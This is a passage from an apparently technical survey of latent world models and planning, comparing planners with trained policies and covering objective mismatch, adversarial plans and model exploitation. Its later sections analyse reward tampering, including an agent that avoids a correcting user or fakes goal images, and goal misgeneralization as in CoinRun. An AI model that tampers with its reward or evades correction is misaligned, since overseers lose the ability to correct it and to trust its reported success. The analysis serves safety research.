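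In another study with similar mazes, again with 25 for training, PLDM reached goals five to eight cells away every time. The two tests differ in other ways, including grid size, but they show that a world model and a planner don't by themselves ensure generalization to new places.

The second study, *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), introduced HWM, in which a coarse world model plans subgoals for a planner that uses a finer one. It also tested three of the policy methods in 20 unseen mazes:

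| Method | 5–8 cells to the goal | 9–12 cells | 13–16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| GCIQL | 85% | 40% | 33% |
| HIQL | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| PLDM | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| HWM with PLDM's world model | 100% | 95% | 83% |

A policy can therefore generalize to new mazes, at least when it is trained on 25 mazes instead of five and the goal isn't too far away. At the longest distance, HIQL did slightly better than PLDM, whose search is subject to the horizon problem. HWM's success rate stayed mostly intact at that distance because its coarse model covers the same route in fewer steps.

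### Changing the objective without retraining

To test transfer to a new task, Sobal and colleagues turned goal-reaching into a chase. A pursuer follows the shortest path to the agent, which has to stay at least 1.4 pixels away for 100 steps. PLDM normally minimizes the summed distance between its predicted latent states and the latent state of the goal. For the chase, the researchers entered the pursuer's position as the goal and reversed the sign of the cost:

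$$J_{\text{reach}}=\sum_{k}\big\|z_{g}-\hat z_{k}\big\|,\qquad J_{\text{flee}}=-\sum_{k}\big\|z_{g}-\hat z_{k}\big\|.$$

The researchers didn't retrain the encoder or the predictor. They couldn't test the goal-conditioned policies, which accept only a state to reach as a task. They could test HILP because its policy accepts any direction in latent space, so they reversed that direction. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance from the pursuer.

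The chase almost fully meets the condition for transfer because the agent moves through the same rooms with the same dynamics as in the recordings, and only the score of each position changes. The world model has no training data about pursuers, so each plan treats the pursuer as standing still, and replanning at every step makes up for this. A task in which the agent had to plan further ahead around the pursuer's reactions would need a model that predicts them.

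HILP also shows that a trained policy doesn't have to be limited to a single task. Its policy is trained for a family of tasks, one for every direction in the latent space, and fleeing happens to be one of them. A planner can handle a larger family, but only if the objective can be computed from predicted states. PLDM can flee because distance in its latent space corresponds well enough to distance in the room, but it would have no such measure for a task such as "move without making noise".

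### Manipulation and real robots

Sobal and colleagues tested only navigation, mostly with a dot or a ball, and always with deterministic dynamics and a full view of the scene. Their results also depend on how PLDM trains its model. When they trained the model with image reconstruction instead, planning succeeded in only 26% of Two-Room trials with good recordings. A version based on the world model of DreamerV3, a later Dreamer system, reached 24%. Every trained policy did far better than either version.

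The HWM study extends the comparison to manipulation. On Push-T, the methods had to reach goals from recordings that they had not trained on:

| Method | 25 steps to the goal | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | 25% | 13% | 0% |
| GCIQL | 40% | 25% | 7.5% |
| HIQL | 55% | 30% | 20% |
| DINO-WM | 84% | 55% | 17% |
| HWM with DINO-WM's world model | 89% | 78% | 61% |

HILP, the best method in Two-Room when recordings were plentiful, did worst here. DINO-WM had a large lead at 25 steps, but HIQL was slightly ahead by 75 steps. Stronger policies than these also exist. LeWAM's policy did much better on Push-T without search, although under different test conditions.

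A trained policy clearly beat an ordinary planner on a real robot. In the HWM study, a Franka robot arm had to pick up a cup or a box and put it down elsewhere. The setting and objects were new to the world models. The study compared V-JEPA 2-AC and HWM with three vision-language-action models, Octo and two π models, which are large policies that learn by imitating robot demonstrations. The planners and Octo were given the task as a goal image, and the π models were given it as a written instruction.

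| Method | Cup | Box | Drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 0% | 0% | 43% |
| π0-FAST-DROID | 52% | 18% | not tested |
| π0.5-DROID | 68% | 36% | not tested |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| HWM with V-JEPA 2-AC's world model | 70% | 60% | 70% |

V-JEPA 2-AC and the lower level of HWM use the same architecture and training data, so lack of data doesn't explain why V-JEPA 2-AC failed with the cup and the box. To carry an object, the arm first has to reach for it and lift it, which can make the scene look less like the goal image. V-JEPA 2-AC's planner gives such movements poor scores, as in the earlier example of a detour through a door. V-JEPA 2-AC opened or closed drawers mainly where a straight push or pull was enough. Subgoals from the coarse model solved much of this problem.

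HWM beat π0.5-DROID by one trial out of 50 with the cup and by 12 trials with the box. HWM learned from roughly 130 hours of robot recordings, while the π models had about 77 times as much training data. But the systems didn't receive the same information, because HWM's goal image shows exactly where the object should end up and the π models' instruction may not. The result supports planning with subgoals as a competitor to large trained policies, and is evidence against planning without subgoals for tasks of this kind.

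*World Action Planner* (2026) tests generalization to combinations of tasks and to new layouts, and its comparisons include π0.5 and Cosmos Policy. A vision-language model proposes actions, and a world model predicts their results so that a search can improve them. To measure the world model's contribution, the researchers removed it and had the robot carry out the proposals directly. The full system performed better, which they attribute to prediction and search because the rest of the system stayed the same. The system can also include a learned policy, so it isn't a pure example of planning without one.

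Another advantage of learning dynamics is that a world model can learn what bad actions do from failed attempts, whereas a policy that imitates its data would learn to repeat the failures. For the new layouts, the researchers had five expert demonstrations and added ten altered versions to train the world model. They also used exploratory movements in simulation and failed attempts on the real robot.

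### Adapting the model during use

All these planners keep the world model fixed after training. AdaJEPA, the system by Wang and colleagues, updates it while the robot acts:

1. Plan with the current model and execute the first block of actions.
2. Compare the predicted latent state with the encoding of what the camera then shows.
3. Take one gradient step to reduce this error on the five most recent transitions.
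4. Plan again with the updated model.

By default, the gradient step changes only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor, and every new episode starts from the original model. The update needs no rewards or demonstrations, because each observation shows what the model should have predicted. A policy can't learn as easily from a single push, because the result doesn't show which other action would have been better.

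Wang and colleagues trained a model on an object-pushing task with four shapes. Adaptation raised its success rate on those shapes by more than 20 percentage points, which they attribute to the model specializing in the one shape being pushed. The fixed model did much worse on three new shapes. Adaptation added fewer percentage points there, but it nearly doubled the success rate.

In unseen mazes, the default update raised the success rate of gradient-based planning from 53.3% to 66.0%. Updating the predictor's first layer block instead of its last raised it to 78.7%. The best choice of layers varied between environments, so 66.0% is the better estimate of the success rate without tuning.

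Changes in the physics of a familiar maze reduced the unadapted model's success less. With gradient-based planning, it succeeded in 82.7% of trials under normal conditions and in 77.3% both when the ball had a fifth of its usual mass and when damping was 20 times as strong. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may infer the changed physics from the several recent frames it receives. The default update raised success with low mass to 80.0% but did not change it with strong damping.

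Adaptation can partly replace training data. Wang and colleagues varied the number of shapes and recordings, and tested each model on shapes it had trained on and on shapes it had not:

| Training data | Known shapes, fixed / adapted | New shapes, fixed / adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 shape, 16,000 recordings | 44% / 77% | 29% / 46% |
| 4 shapes, 4,000 recordings each | 51% / 81% | 36% / 52% |

Both models had the same number of recordings, so variety helped with and without adaptation. A model with 1,000 recordings of one shape rose from 28% to 61% on that shape, above the 54% that a fixed model reached on known shapes after training on 64,000 recordings.

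The updates add only 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning in the systems that Wang and colleagues timed. They resemble the memory of past errors that Lee and colleagues used to counter stalls, but they change the model's weights, so they can affect its predictions more broadly.

Adaptation can't supply everything that is missing from training. When Wang and colleagues coloured the block or its outline red, adaptation helped only modestly, probably because the model used colour to tell the block from its outline. When they decoded the adapted model's predictions into pictures, an unfamiliar object often appeared as a similar shape from the training data. Even so, the model predicted the object's movements well enough to make pushing it more successful.

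## Why accurate world models can still produce bad plans

AdaJEPA and ordinary training both update the world model to reduce prediction error, but lower error doesn't always lead to better plans. Training minimizes the average error on recorded transitions, while a planner uses the model to rank action sequences, many of which are unlike anything in the recordings.

Suppose a robot arm moves through empty space in 95% of the recorded steps and touches the block in the other 5%. Model A is off by 1 millimetre in free movement and 10 millimetres during contact, so its average error is 1.45 millimetres. Model B is off by 2 millimetres in both cases. Model A has the lower average error, but a planner will probably push the block more accurately with model B.

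### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. In a system like PETS, training maximizes the likelihood of the recorded next states, while planning maximizes the predicted reward. The reward appears only in the planning objective, so training cannot give more weight to the prediction errors that will matter for planning.

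Lambert and colleagues used PETS to train 1,000 models of the cart-and-pole task and 2,400 of half-cheetah. They compared each model's accuracy, measured by the likelihood it assigned to test data, with the average reward that the planner earned over ten trials. When the test data came from expert trajectories, the planner tended to earn more with models that had a higher likelihood. When the data covered the whole range of states and actions, there was no clear trend.

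They also made a working cart-and-pole model worse at control without making it less accurate. They changed only its last layer, about 1% of the parameters, searching for values that lowered the reward and penalizing any loss of likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. The planned actions looked much the same except at one moment in the trial. This proves that accurate models with poor control exist, but not how common they are, because ordinary training doesn't search for them.

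As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training examples close to an expert trajectory, which reduced the data the planner needed to learn the cart-and-pole task. But the method requires a good trajectory in advance, which is what the planner is supposed to find. Training only on points very close to the trajectory also hurt performance, because the planner's actions vary and soon lead away from it. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several families of later solutions and still describes the best way to train a model as an unresolved question.

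### Evidence from latent world models

Prediction loss is even harder to interpret when a model predicts latent states, because each model has its own latent scale. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, therefore measured LeWorldModel's errors in physical units. They trained a decoder to read positions and angles from the latent states of real frames, froze it, and applied it to predicted latent states. They then trained the released models for five more epochs and tested the planner after each one on Push-T:

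| Extra epochs | Change in one-step error | Success, all trials | Success where recordings are sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

Prediction error and planning success both improved in the first epoch. After that, prediction error kept falling but planning success barely changed. Across the 15 later checkpoints (five epochs for each of three training runs), the correlation between error and success was −0.01. The task was still hard enough to show further improvement. When blocks started in rarely recorded positions, the planner failed in more than a tenth of trials, and success stopped rising there too.

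The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the later checkpoints differed in error by only about 15%, and Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation can't resolve differences in success smaller than 4 to 7 percentage points. Their Two-Room result is more informative. Further training cut one-step error by 93%, yet success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). Maes and colleagues had left open why LeWorldModel did less well in Two-Room, and this result makes one-step prediction error an unlikely cause.

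A planner feeds each prediction into the next, so one-step error also doesn't fully measure how well a model will work for planning. In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) changed LeWorldModel's training to address this and a second problem, which they call latent shortcuts. A goal can be close in latent space but too many steps away for the planner, as in the earlier example of the dot and the door. Their method, RC-aux, trains the model on chains of its own predictions. It also trains a small network to estimate whether one latent state is reachable from another within a given number of steps. The labels come from the recordings. If one state appeared 12 steps after another, the pair counts as reachable within 15 steps but not within 10.

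They tested each part on Two-Room and on Wall, a similar task in which a dot has to pass through a door in a wall:

| Version of LeWorldModel | Wall | Two-Room |
|---|---|---|
| Original training, equally long | 52.8% | 84.8% |
| Multi-step prediction only | 69.6% | 86.4% |
| Reachability only | 60.0% | 92.4% |
| Both | 74.8% | 93.2% |
| Both, with reachability in the planner's score | 83.6% | 98.0% |

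Multi-step prediction alone raised success on Wall by 17 points, so better prediction can help a great deal when training covers as many steps as the planner uses. On Reacher, Push-T and the cube task, the complete method changed success by −0.4 to +4.4 points, less than the variation between groups of test episodes. Like Progress-JEPA's step count, the reachability estimate acts as a learned value function once the planner uses it.

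In *ATM*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor of planning success than prediction loss. They froze each world model and trained a small network to recover the action from the latent states before and after it. If two different actions cause nearly the same change in latent state, the planner has little basis for choosing between them. On the cube task, the rank correlation with planning success was 0.50 for prediction loss and 0.81 for the accuracy of action recovery.

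Adding a loss term to LeWorldModel's training so that actions could be recovered from real frames raised success from 74% to 84% on the cube task, from 87% to 92% in Two-Room and from 96% to 100% on Push-T. PLDM's loss already included a similar term. When Chen and colleagues applied the term to the model's predictions instead, success on the cube task rose only to 78%. The predictor receives the action as an input, so its output can contain a trace of the action that real frames lack. But in Two-Room and on Push-T, applying the term to predictions worked at least as well as applying it to real frames.

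The individual success rates in this study may be unreliable. When Cheung and He repeated the cube test with the same model, success ranged from 58% to 84% depending on the random seed. The rank correlations are more convincing because they use results from many models.

### The optimizer's curse

Search can also produce bad plans, because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted score. That score may be high only because the world model overestimates the plan, which researchers call model exploitation. It requires no intention, since picking the highest score is enough to cause it.

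Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decisions of every kind. The Effective Altruism Forum's article *Optimizer's curse* quotes their example of three options with a true value of zero. The estimate for each option is right on average, but has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so anyone who picks that option should expect a disappointment of 0.85. A planner compares many more options:

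| Equally good candidates | 3 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

The overestimate grows slowly. If $M$ is the largest of $N$ such errors, then for any $t>0$

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\le\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big]\le N e^{t^2/2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[M]\le\frac{\ln N}{t}+\frac{t}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where it equals $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. This limit is 3.7 for a thousand candidates and 5.3 for a million.

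The table assumes independent errors. Similar plans share many of their errors, so a thousand similar candidates behave like a smaller number of independent ones. The overestimate also shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their paper.

Overestimating a plan's score does harm when it leads the planner to choose a bad plan over a good one. If all plans are equally good, the planner loses nothing by picking the most overrated one. Suppose one plan has a true score of 2, all the others have a true score of 0, and every prediction has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The good plan has the highest predicted score 67% of the time when there are 9 other plans, but only 12% of the time when there are 999. A larger search usually finds more good plans too, so it makes the choice worse only when it adds mostly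 bad plans with large prediction errors.

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a paper on planning for self-driving cars, relate the overestimate to the resulting loss. Let $J(a)$ be a plan's predicted score, $J^\star(a)$ its true score and $e(a)=J(a)-J^\star(a)$ the model's error. The planner picks $\hat a$, but the best plan is $a^\star$. Since $\hat a$ has the highest predicted score, $J(\hat a)\ge J(a^\star)$, and therefore

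$$e(\hat a)\;\ge\;\underbrace{J^\star(a^\star)-J^\star(\hat a)}_{\text{loss from the wrong choice}}+\;e(a^\star).$$

If the model is right on average about each fixed plan, $e(a^\star)$ averages zero, so the expected loss is at most the expected overestimate of the chosen plan.

The same inequality limits the loss to $e(\hat a)-e(a^\star)$, so only the model's errors for the selected plan and the best plan matter. This is another reason average error is a poor guide, since recordings may contain many examples of ordinary behaviour but nothing like the selected plan.

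### When more search makes the plan worse

Tian, Wen and Li measured this effect in released latent world models in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026). They call a plan adversarial if the model predicts that it reaches the goal but it fails when executed. They compare such plans to adversarial images. If a computer adjusts a picture until a classifier labels it a cat with 99% confidence, the result may be a mosaic of coloured blocks.

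The main example is DINO-WM on Wall. The cross-entropy method searched for 30 rounds with 300 candidates each, and the current plan was executed after every round, always from the original starting state. Over 148 problems, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30. Extending the search to 60 rounds lowered it to 28%. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the true cost began to rise after round 11. LeWorldModel showed smaller declines, from 68% to 64% on the cube task and from 80% to 77% in Two-Room.

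The way CEM narrows its search helps explain the decline. Suppose the candidates' true costs have variance $\tau^2$ and the model's errors have variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the true costs. On average, the share of a predicted difference between two candidates that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

As the rounds go on, the candidates become more alike, so the variance in their true costs, $\tau^2$, shrinks. If the errors shrink more slowly, the planner increasingly selects candidates for their prediction errors. On the Wall task, Tian and colleagues found that 85% of a predicted difference in cost carried over to the true costs at round 10, but only 44% at round 20. In this simple model, the error variance would have grown from 18% to 127% of the variance in true costs.

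To compare planners, the researchers counted the problems that a planner solved after at least one round and the share of these that its final plan failed. They call this share the adversarial rate. They calculated it for 13 combinations, including some with JEPA-WM, another released latent world model:

| Task | World model and planner | Adversarial rate | Solved problems that the final plan failed |
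|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM with MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM with CEM | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM with MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM with CEM | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| Reacher | LeWorldModel with CEM | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel with MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWorldModel with CEM | 16% | 25 of 152 |
| Push-T | LeWorldModel with CEM | 8% | 15 of 178 |
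| Push-T | JEPA-WM with CEM | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| Push-T | DINO-WM with CEM | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| Two-Room | LeWorldModel with CEM | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| Two-Room | LeWorldModel with MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM with CEM | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The rates vary widely even for a single world model. DINO-WM with CEM lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on Push-T or PointMaze. The PointMaze result agrees with an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, who found almost no gap there between the predicted and true results of CEM's plans.

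The adversarial rate overstates how much an engineer could gain by stopping the search earlier. On Wall, CEM solved 122 of the 148 problems (82%) after at least one round, but no single round solved more than 56%. Some problems were evidently solvable in only a few of the rounds, and the planner cannot identify those rounds.

The high rates on Wall, the most dramatic example, come largely from a data error. In the released recordings, an action moves the dot twice as far in the images as in the stored positions. DINO-WM learned both relationships and underestimates by half how far an action moves the dot's position, so the search found plans with actions that were too large. After the researchers trained the model further on corrected positions, CEM's success rose to 82% and its adversarial rate fell to 5%. Ordinary checks would have missed the error because the model's validation loss looked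 normal. Tian and colleagues don't trace LeWorldModel's 47% on Reacher to any similar error.

### Detecting and repairing bad plans

Adversarial plans are hard to screen out. Tian and colleagues tried several scores for separating them from plans that still worked. They report the probability that a score correctly ranks a random pair containing one plan of each kind, so guessing gives 50%. The predicted cost achieved 51% on Wall and 55% on the cube task. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing. No score, including the size of the planned actions, exceeded 63%.

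These scores fail because the planner has already searched for a predicted future that looks like success. On the cube task, the predicted final states of 95% of the adversarial plans were as close to the training data as real frames are. Limiting actions to the range seen in the recordings raised success on Wall from 39% to 52%, but the adversarial rate on the cube task stayed at 16%. There the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted.

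The repair that worked best compares a plan's actions with its predicted states. The researchers trained a small network $g$ on real recordings to estimate the action from two consecutive latent states. In these world models, each step stands for a block of five commands, and many blocks lead to the same result. Moving right and then up, for example, can end in the same place as moving up and then right. Two states can therefore reveal the sum of the commands but not their order. For a plan with $B$ blocks, the round-trip check measures

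$$r(a)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\big\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\|^2,$$

where $s(a_t)$ is the sum of the commands in block $t$. The planner adds this mismatch, suitably scaled, to the cost of every candidate. If a plan contains a large movement but the model predicts a change that usually follows a smaller one, the plan gets a penalty.

The check only has to change which candidate a single search selects, so it can help without identifying bad plans across different problems. On Wall, it raised CEM's success rate from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. MPPI with JEPA-WM improved from 56% to 94% on the same task. On the cube task, success rose from 64% to 79%. The world models did not change, and planning took only 0.2% to 3.1% longer in the timed cases. On Reacher, where joint torques do not simply add up to a movement, success rose only from 37% to 41%.

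All these figures are for a single search without replanning. With replanning, the check still raised success on the cube task from 70% to 81%. On Wall it made almost no difference (89% against 88%), because the released setup stops each search after 10 rounds and the planner can recover with its second plan. The check also did not significantly help planners with low adversarial rates, and several did somewhat worse with it. CEM with JEPA-WM dropped from 67% to 52% on Push-T. An engineer should therefore measure the adversarial rate first, which requires executing plans in a simulator or on a robot.

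### What the exploitability theorem proves

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether any imperfect model can be safe from exploitation. It defines the problem in terms of rankings. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ under the true dynamics $T$, and $J_{T'}(\pi)$ the same quantity under the model $T'$. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies with

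$$J_T(\pi)>J_T(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi')>J_{T'}(\pi).$$

In other words, the model ranks at least one pair of policies in the wrong order. "Policy" here means any rule for choosing actions, so this includes planners. The definition follows an earlier one for reward hacking, which compares two reward functions instead of two sets of dynamics.

The main theorem covers large policy sets, meaning those that contain every small variation of at least one policy. For any such set, an imperfect model either ranks all the policies in the order of their true values or reverses at least one pair, unless all the policies have the same predicted value or all have the same true value. In the proof, if a small change to a policy raises its true value but lowers its predicted value, the original and changed policies are a reversed pair. If no such change exists anywhere, the two rankings must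 be the same.

The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. For a finite list of policies, the paper finds no simple condition that guarantees a safe model, although a similar condition exists for reward functions.

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will encounter it or how often the planner will choose wrongly. A model counts as exploitable whether it misranks two routes that differ by a hundredth of a second or sends a robot off a ledge. DINO-WM's adversarial rate of 0% on PointMaze is therefore compatible with the theorem. The proof also assumes finite numbers of states and actions, while most robots have continuous ones.

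A second theorem deals with the size of the reversals. Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the model's predictions and reality for any state and action, meaning the largest possible difference in the probability they assign to any event. The paper calls a pair $\varepsilon$-exploitable if the model prefers one policy by more than $\varepsilon$ while reality prefers the other by more than $\varepsilon$. This can't happen as long as the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is no longer than

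$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times as accurate, with $\delta=0.0001$, extends the horizon only to 101 steps. The safe horizon grows roughly with the square root of accuracy, which means that long plans need extremely accurate models.

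The bound is of little use for models like LeWorldModel, which predict a single next state, because total variation distance ignores how far apart two states are. If the model predicts with certainty that a block will stop one millimetre from its true stopping point, $\delta$ is 1, its maximum. The safe horizon is then $1+\varepsilon$, barely more than one step, even if the error would never affect a plan. $\delta$ is also a worst case over all states and actions, so one bad prediction in a state the robot never visits can determine the bound.

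### Comparing the remedies

Tian and colleagues tested several remedies with CEM and DINO-WM on the same 148 Wall problems, without replanning:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| 60 search rounds instead of 30 | 28% |
| CEM with 30 rounds | 39% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Actions limited to the recorded range | 52% |
| Search stopped at its best round | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement in an ensemble | 61% |
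| Check that recovers each command separately | 64% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| Model trained on corrected positions, no check | 82% |

Ensembles help in two ways. Averaging the predictions of five networks reduces independent errors to about 45% of their original size, so the winner among a thousand equally good candidates would be overrated by 1.4 standard deviations instead of 3.2. The planner can also penalize plans on which the networks disagree, which steers it away from unfamiliar ones. PETS uses only the averaging. Neither method corrects errors that the networks share. In the Wall experiment, all five presumably learned from the same inconsistent positions, which may be why the ensemble did worse than the round-trip check.

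Qu and colleagues note that a penalty for uncertainty keeps the planner where the model is reliable, but also makes it miss improvements beyond the recorded behaviour. A large penalty can rule out a good plan merely because nobody has tried it.

Training the world model on the outcomes of the planner's own plans helps correct the errors that mislead the planner. The system executes a plan, records what happens and adds the result to the training data. If the model overrated the plan, the new data show the mistake. PETS and PlaNet do this during normal training, and it helped PlaNet on every task.

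Agrawal and colleagues got a less encouraging result with gradient-based planning and DINO-WM. They repeatedly planned, executed the plans in a simulator, and retrained the model on the outcomes. Success rose from 68% to 88% in PointMaze but stayed at 76% on Push-T and 80% on Wall. Their other method, training on deliberately altered recordings, did better on all three tasks and reached 96% on Wall. They conclude that missing data were not necessarily the main problem, because retraining on the planner's proposals left the planning objective as rough as before.

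Additional trajectories may have added less for DINO-WM than for PlaNet because DINO-WM already had expert recordings, whereas PlaNet began with random movements. The failure may also be specific to gradient-based planning, which depends on how smoothly the predictions change with the actions. Agrawal and colleagues' results don't show whether the same retraining would help CEM.

Learning from the planner's mistakes also requires letting it make them, which is unacceptable for cars on public roads. Qu and colleagues instead used weaker drivers and scripted disturbances to cause failures in simulation, then trained their world model on the results.

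### Trained policies exploit world models too

Model exploitation affects learned policies as well as planners. Dreamer trains its policy on trajectories that its world model generates, so training favours any behaviour that the model overrates. *Mismatched No More* warns that a reinforcement learning agent may seek out the small fraction of states where an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, the phrase "model exploitation" became common after work from 2018 and 2019 on policies trained with learned models.

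Planning and policy training differ mainly in when they optimize. A planner searches for actions with high predicted scores at every decision and then discards the result, while policy training searches over many updates and stores the behaviour it finds in the policy's weights. If an engineer corrects the world model, a planner uses the corrected predictions at its next decision, but a policy has to be trained again. A policy that learns only from real outcomes has no world model errors to exploit, but it can still exploit a badly chosen reward.

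## Where the goal is held in a planner and in a trained policy

A planner's objective and world model are separate parts, so an engineer can replace the objective before the next decision. A trained policy has no separate part for its goal, only weights that determine its actions, and an observer has to infer from those actions what the policy tends to achieve.

### Three sources of a planner's objective

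The objective in PETS is a hand-written formula that people can read and that training does not change. For a running robot, it might add up forward speed and subtract a small penalty for effort.

PlaNet works from images and uses a learned reward predictor as its objective. An engineer can't read this objective from the weights, but can test it by encoding an image and checking the predicted reward.

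DINO-WM and LeWorldModel plan by minimizing the latent distance to a goal image. The operator chooses the image, but the encoder determines which differences between images count, and neither encoder learned what operators care about. The image may also specify more than the operator intends. For example, a picture of the block in its outline also includes the robot arm, so moving the arm to its pictured position reduces the distance too.

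### What each system would do if it could alter its reward

A program usually computes rewards from sensor input, and people sometimes correct the program. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when a system has an incentive to interfere with this process. It could change the program or feed it false input. In one of their hypothetical examples of false input, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that makes the car appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

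Everitt and colleagues call tampering an instrumental goal if the system is able to tamper and doing so would raise its reward. Whether it would depends on what exactly the system adds up. Let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function installed at time $t$, and let $k$ be the present. A system might maximize either of these sums:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_{t=k+1}^{m}R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

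The left-hand sum adds up the rewards the system will receive, so a plan that rewrites the reward function and then collects inflated rewards gets a high score. The right-hand sum uses the present reward function for every future state, so rewriting the function gains nothing. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to a 2007 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber.

They illustrate the difference with a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. The installed reward function wrongly rewards rocks. It gets corrected if the agent passes a user, and the agent can also flip the sign of either reward by stepping on certain tiles. The best strategy depends on the agent's design:

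- An agent that maximizes received reward makes both signs positive and collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- An agent that uses its present reward function, but foresees that a new function would change its later actions, avoids the user and collects rocks.
- An agent that uses its present function and plans as if it will never change has no incentive to avoid the user or to touch the tiles. It accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

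PETS closely matches the last design. It predicts the states that follow from a fixed sequence of actions and scores them with the current formula. If some action could rewrite the formula, the planner would neither favor that action for doing so nor try to protect the formula. This holds only if the formula affects the world solely through the robot's actions. If people reacted to a screen showing the robot's current objective, changing the objective could become useful.

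False input is a bigger problem for PETS, because its "state" consists of measurements. If a certain movement makes a faulty sensor report a higher speed in the recorded data, the networks will learn to predict the higher reading, and the planner will choose that movement. Everitt and colleagues discuss applying the reward to the system's belief about the underlying situation instead of to the raw observation. This helps only if the reward function interprets the belief correctly.

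PlaNet is a mixed case because its reward predictor is fixed during any one search but is retrained on the rewards received in new episodes. Within a search, the planner scores future states with its current objective. But if the robot accidentally disturbs the reward process and its reward jumps, the next round of training trains the predictor to expect high rewards in such states, and the planner starts choosing actions that lead to them. Over the course of training, PlaNet can therefore come to behave like the agent that maximizes received reward. After training ends, tampering with the reward signal no longer affects its behaviour, because PlaNet doesn't use received rewards to plan.

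DINO-WM and LeWorldModel have no reward signal to alter. Replacing the stored goal image wouldn't improve a plan's score either, because the search scores every plan against the current goal image. But the score depends on what the camera shows, so holding a photograph of the finished task in front of the lens could bring the measured distance to the goal close to zero. A planner would find this trick only if its world model predicted the effect, which would normally require training recordings of something similar.

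Everitt and colleagues also point out that retraining a predictive model can change what its internal states mean, so that an unchanged reward function favours different behaviour. A planner with a goal image can fix this by encoding the image again whenever the encoder changes. Systems like AdaJEPA, which update the encoder while the robot acts, need to do this repeatedly.

A policy can learn to tamper with its reward signal without predicting anything. If its actions happen to raise the signal during training, the algorithm makes those actions more likely.

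### CoinRun and the goals of trained policies

A policy can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is correct and nobody tampers with it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10, for reaching the coin.

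During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places. The trained agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same reward, so the reward didn't distinguish between the two goals. This combination of intact skills and a wrong goal is called goal misgeneralization.

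The same paper describes an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in mazes. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time. The paper also describes an agent that was rewarded only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. This agent trained where chests were plentiful and keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

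To separate a wrong goal from mere incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$. One is that an agent was pursuing some reward function, and the other is that a fixed rule without a goal produced the path. Goal misgeneralization requires low reward together with

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)>p_{\text{device}}(\tau).$$

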